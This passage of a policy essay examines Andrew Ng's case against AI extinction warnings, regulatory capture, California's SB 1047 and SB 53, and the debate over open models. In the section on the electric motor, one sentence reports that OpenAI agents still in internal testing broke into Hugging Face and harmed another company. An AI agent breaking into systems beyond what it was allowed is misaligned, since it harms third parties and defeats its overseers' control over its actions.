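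The third panellist, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, thought the choice between open and closed AI was artificial. She pointed out that nuclear physicists publish openly while governments tightly control uranium and other fissile material.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the announcement had drawn more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

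Forlini's main complaint was that Coxon's warning was vague, as Ng had said of such warnings in 2023. Coxon published no documents, described no particular decision that had gone wrong and proposed no law. But she gave him credit for reportedly giving up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was due to go public. If that report is right, he gave up a lot of money to speak, so money is unlikely to have been his motive.

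The warning also failed to persuade Donald Trump, the person best placed to act on it. When reporters asked him two days later whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing to China. But members of Congress proposed new rules that week, and the European Commission called for global ones.

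Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the AI boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting "found imitation rather than coordination". Within days of Coxon's post, tech workers were jokingly copying its format and replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones. Imitation explains how this could spread without anyone planning it, but doesn't show what the companies' leaders hoped the message would achieve.

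Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, was as sceptical as Ng. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf 2026), he dismissed the companies' calls for regulation as "theater" and said that they wanted total control over how governments regulated them. He also suggested a motive that Ng had not mentioned. Once OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly traded, he argued, they will have to explain missed targets to shareholders every quarter, and saving humanity would be a convenient excuse. Jordan also thought that free Chinese models might take most of the two companies' customers, which would give the companies a strong reason to want limits on such models.

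Jordan offered no evidence about what the companies' leaders privately believe. He also said that young researchers who resign only appear to give up money, because they already have their stock options. This claim conflicts with the report about Coxon's shares, although Jordan was speaking of such resignations in general.

### What the companies have asked for

Companies' lobbying is better evidence than guesses about their motives. The most obvious support for Ng is Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Altman also said that the rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating, but Ng could fairly reply that the threshold for requiring a license is easy to lower once the agency exists.

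*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The paper defines capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so weak rules can count as well as strict ones. Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none, the opposite of what the companies are accused of seeking. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. In the made-up example above, the licence would add 0.2% to that cost.

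The other doubter thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build moats because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason was plausible in early 2024 but is not now. A former congressional staffer described a subtler form of what Ng fears, in which a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then has little new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up. Most of the experts did not think that anyone had captured American AI policy yet.

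*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the industry argues against rules much more than it argues for them. The study examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on Europe's AI Act and three global AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of capture. The most common kind involved narratives, dominated by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover and on how broadly the researchers defined capture. Ng made the same argument when he said that licensing would "crush innovation".

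*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives Ng more support. It argues that lawmakers in a hurry to protect people from a frightening technology may instead expose them to regulatory capture, because a few rich companies care more about the details than the public does and know more about the technology. This makes capture likely but doesn't show whether it would make the rules stricter or looser. Wei and colleagues report that in Europe, companies fought the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and some tried to widen its exemption for open source. Open developers can also lobby for rules that suit them.

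The largest tech companies have also mostly not spread fear of extinction, which weakens the charge. In late 2024 the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter collected what the heads of the most valuable tech companies had said about extinction, and only Musk had said outright that AI might cause it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the danger "overhyped". Ng could narrow the charge to companies that sell access to closed models, in which case it would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

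Even these companies do not all act alike. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, which Ng also opposed. In July 2026, when officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Ng's claim a few weeks later that the companies behind the warnings were lobbying against open models, unless OpenAI's lobbyists were saying something else in private. Anthropic fits the claim better. Meta, Microsoft and others signed a letter supporting open models that month, but Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed it and had published its own position.

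The investor David Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The article relays a second-hand claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the company "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Even if he did, expecting to outgrow every competitor is different from asking the government to shut them out.

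### Ng's own interests

Ng has interests of his own. AI Fund's start-ups benefit from free models and from light rules on the companies that make them. Ng told the Senate that talk of extinction was discouraging students from entering the field, which could also mean fewer customers for DeepLearning.AI and Coursera. Several experts in Wei's study said that companies had pushed governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, the approach Ng recommends. Wei and colleagues warn that some accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve the accuser.

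None of this makes Ng wrong, just as a possible profit from licensing does not make Altman wrong. Ng also held his view before he founded AI Fund. He made his joke about Mars in 2015, although he already had a stake in teaching AI through Coursera. In February of that year, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He has sounded more cheerful about it since OpenAI grew, which one would not expect if he needed the fear to protect the company.

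## The campaign against California's SB 1047 and for open models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), and the legislature passed an amended version at the end of August. Ng opposed the bill in letters in The Batch and then, as it was about to reach the governor, in an article for TIME.

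### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), relied on compute thresholds, which are cut-offs based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Until 2027 it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on extra data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the calculation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

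The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

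SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, publish a safety plan with sensitive details removed, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

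The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. But the safety plan had to address what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards.

The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety at imminent risk. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages.

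### The electric motor

Ng's main objection was that the bill regulated a technology rather than its applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, he defined a technology as a tool that people can apply to many problems, and an application as a specific use of it to meet a particular need. His example was the electric motor, a technology that becomes an application when somebody puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. This might prevent some bombs from being made, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines.

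Ng had already used the comparison to argue against compute thresholds. In 2023 he told the Senate that a 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender, but either could drive an armed drone or the machinery of a bioweapons laboratory. Horsepower is therefore a poor measure of danger, and he thought the same was true of an AI model's size.

Ng is right that compute is a crude measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also warns that a compute threshold can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. But a bigger motor only turns a shaft with more force, whereas models trained with more compute tend to gain abilities that smaller ones lack, such as finding obscure flaws in software. SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to test for danger, not as proof of danger.

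A motor also contributes much less to a bomb than a capable model can to a cyberattack. The bomb-maker still has to design and build the rest of the bomb, but a model can write the malicious code and, if someone connects it to the right tools, carry out the attack.

The incidents of 2026 exposed another problem with Ng's distinction. He told the Senate that an AI system is a technology while a company is still testing it in its data centre, with no outside users. OpenAI's agents were at this stage when they broke into Hugging Face. They harmed another company even though a regulator of applications would have had no product to inspect.

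### What Ng wanted instead

Ng supported some regulation. He wanted an application's obligations to increase with its risk and its number of users, so that a medical device would face stricter rules than a chatbot. He also wanted the law to require transparency from the largest platforms. He told the Senate that YouTube's recommendation system had amplified hateful content for years because the company had tuned it to maximise engagement, and that even YouTube's employees were not broadly aware of this. He supported a proposed law that would give outside researchers access to social media companies' data, and wanted it to cover any company that delivers content to a large audience.

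During the fight over SB 1047, Ng wrote in another letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, that he would also welcome standard watermarks for AI-generated content, more spending on safety research, and a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography.

These are reasonable ideas, but they suit some harms better than others. The number of users is a good guide to how far misinformation might spread but a poor one to the risk of a bioweapon, because one competent user may be enough. And no one knows how many people use an open model once copies are circulating.

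### Ng's claims and the final bill

Several of Ng's objections were to provisions that Wiener removed in August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. The table compares Ng's objections with the text that passed.

| Ng's objection | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
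| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury and could go to jail | No perjury penalty, although existing law on false documents still applied |
| A new Frontier Model Division with a five-person board could dictate standards | No division; an existing agency would write the rules and a nine-member board, with one seat for open source, would approve them |
| Officials could lower the fine-tuning threshold until it caught small teams | Nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have a developer's duties, and officials could not change this |
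| Developers would answer for what other people do with their models | Partly true, if the developer broke its duties and the model materially enabled the harm |
| The duties are too vague to follow | "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, but much still depended on what was "reasonable" or "appropriate" |

Ng's warning about jail was exaggerated even before the amendments. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's dangers would not count as perjury. Ng partly recognised this, since he suggested that developers take expert advice to show they did not intend to lie.

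In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 29 August 2024), Ng acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill "less bad", but still argued that nobody who provides a technology can guarantee that it will never be misused. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Wiener noted that people harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law.

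Wiener also gave a simplified account of the bill when he told its critics in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the final text, an imminent threat to public safety was enough, and an injury or damage to property did not have to be catastrophic.

Ng's better complaint was that the bill was vague. Courts have long judged whether drivers and doctors took reasonable care, but they have never judged how carefully someone released a frontier model. Ng feared that a jury would apply later standards to a decision that had seemed sensible when the developer made it. Some of the drafting was also confusing. Read literally, one part of the definition of a modified copy covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that people most often do.

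Ng was also partly right about open models. The bill would have required a company such as Meta to take reasonable care to prevent other people from using its largest models to cause a catastrophe. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng observed that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards. If tests showed that such a model could help someone make a bioweapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to release the weights. Wiener wrote that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open models, and volunteers and start-ups did fall far below its thresholds.

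Bengio (2024) more or less accepted this in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article for Fortune. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of the time. He and Ng therefore agreed that safeguards on an open model can fail. Ng concluded that the law should not hold developers responsible when this happens, while Bengio concluded that developers should find out how dangerous a model is before they release it.

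### Who wanted the bill

Most large AI companies fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they were using fear to obtain regulation. Wiener said that large tech companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The opponents included the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, also lists OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for stricter regulation. Under Wiener's bill, developers would have assessed their own models and would not have needed a government license to release them.

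Anthropic is the main exception. KQED reports that the company first refused to support the bill without changes to "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", a complaint much like Ng's. After the August amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That position gives Ng's charge some support, but Anthropic had asked Wiener to weaken the bill, which does not fit well with trying to build a barrier against competitors.

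Start-up investors also opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Fei-Fei Li, who was reportedly developing an AI start-up herself (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), argued that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Her objection mostly fails for open models, because the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

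The bill's best-known academic supporters were Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Pillay and Booth (2024) report that the four called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in a letter to California's leaders. The co-sponsors were all advocacy groups.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that those risks were "not the focus", and named new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid instead. The bill's text mostly supports him, although its clause about models acting with little human oversight could cover an early loss of control. Ng's description of the bill as a product of science fiction therefore fits some supporters'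 fears better than it fits the harms the bill lists.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models because of their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. This objection is close to Ng's argument about motors.

Newsom drew a different lesson from it. He worried that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, which could be a reason to regulate more models rather than fewer. He did not mention open source. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener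 complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He quoted Newsom's call for regulation based on evidence, but not Newsom's statement that "safety protocols must be adopted". Ng thanked LeCun, Li and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, and warned that some people would keep using stories about superintelligence to pass bad laws.

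### The laws that followed

Newsom set up a group of experts, and its report led to a second bill from Wiener, SB 53. The governor signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

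SB 53 still regulates a technology, in Ng's sense, but it drops much of what he disliked about SB 1047, including the duty to take reasonable care over what other people do with a model. Its emphasis on disclosure resembles his proposal to the Senate, although he wanted transparency about how products affect the public rather than about how developers manage catastrophic risks.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The next month, in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng called its requirements "ambiguous and unreasonable" and said the act would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Ng was happier with Texas, which had narrowed a bill like SB 1047 to deal mainly with specific applications.

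Ng wanted Congress to temporarily stop states from passing such laws. He argued that lobbyists find it easiest to push through rules against competitors when a technology is new and legislators don't yet understand it. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Ng conceded that ten years was perhaps too long and suggested two.

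In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state laws limiting AI development. Ng supported it in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, arguing that one badly designed state law could hold back AI across the country. Just Security explains that the plan would displace state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety, which would include SB 53. Ng's concern about fifty sets of rules is fair, but overriding state laws without a federal disclosure law to replace them would leave the public with less of the transparency he says he wants. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress should set minimum standards and let states go further, so that legislators could learn from several experiments at once.

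Ng did accept one federal measure aimed at models themselves. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than earlier models at finding software flaws, the White House created a voluntary scheme in 2026 for developers to share frontier models with the government. Ng thought the cybersecurity risk was real and the scheme was a reasonable compromise.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists deliberate misuse and loss of control among the possible risks. Ng wrote in 2025 that European regulators had come to see many of the Act's protections as unhelpful and had relaxed some of them. They have since relaxed more, but by delaying the kind of rule that Ng prefers.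 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in 2026, reports that the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties mostly concern particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

There is little evidence so far that these laws have hurt small or open developers, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027. Small developers are largely exempt, so any damage would probably come from large companies deciding to release fewer open models. Meta did launch a closed model in 2026 after years of giving its models away, but the Chinese company Alibaba also closed its best models, apparently to earn more from them. Both decisions can be explained without a safety law.

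### For and against open models

Ng argued in TIME that open models let academics study advanced AI, find its flaws and propose remedies, and that they stop a few companies from controlling the market. He also argued that free models give people access to AI that they could not afford to build. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model in January 2025, he added that if America obstructed open source, businesses would come to depend on models that reflect China's values.

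By July 2026 much of the industry was making similar arguments. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies backing that month's letter in favour of open models. The letter also argued that attackers can breach or misuse closed models. OpenAI signed it later. According to BetaKit, Amodei, whose company Anthropic had not signed, denied opposing open models and said he was worried about Chinese companies training their AI on the output of American models.

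Ng's prediction about China has held up well. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb and DoorDash among these companies. The chairs called the adoption a security risk that would take years to undo. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which Ng might dislike, and to build up American open models, which he has long wanted.

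The main argument against open models is that a developer can't correct a mistake after releasing the model. Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer do anything about it. A company that sells access to a closed model can at least fix the flaw or close the account.

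Cyberattacks are now a practical test of the two positions. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, as Ng's critics had feared, but also with illicitly resold access to other models, so keeping a model closed does not always keep it from criminals. The centre found the attacks faster and cheaper rather than new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports Ng's emphasis on defence for the open models available in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the models SB 1047 was written for, which could help someone cause mass casualties, because a software update cannot protect people from a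 new pathogen.
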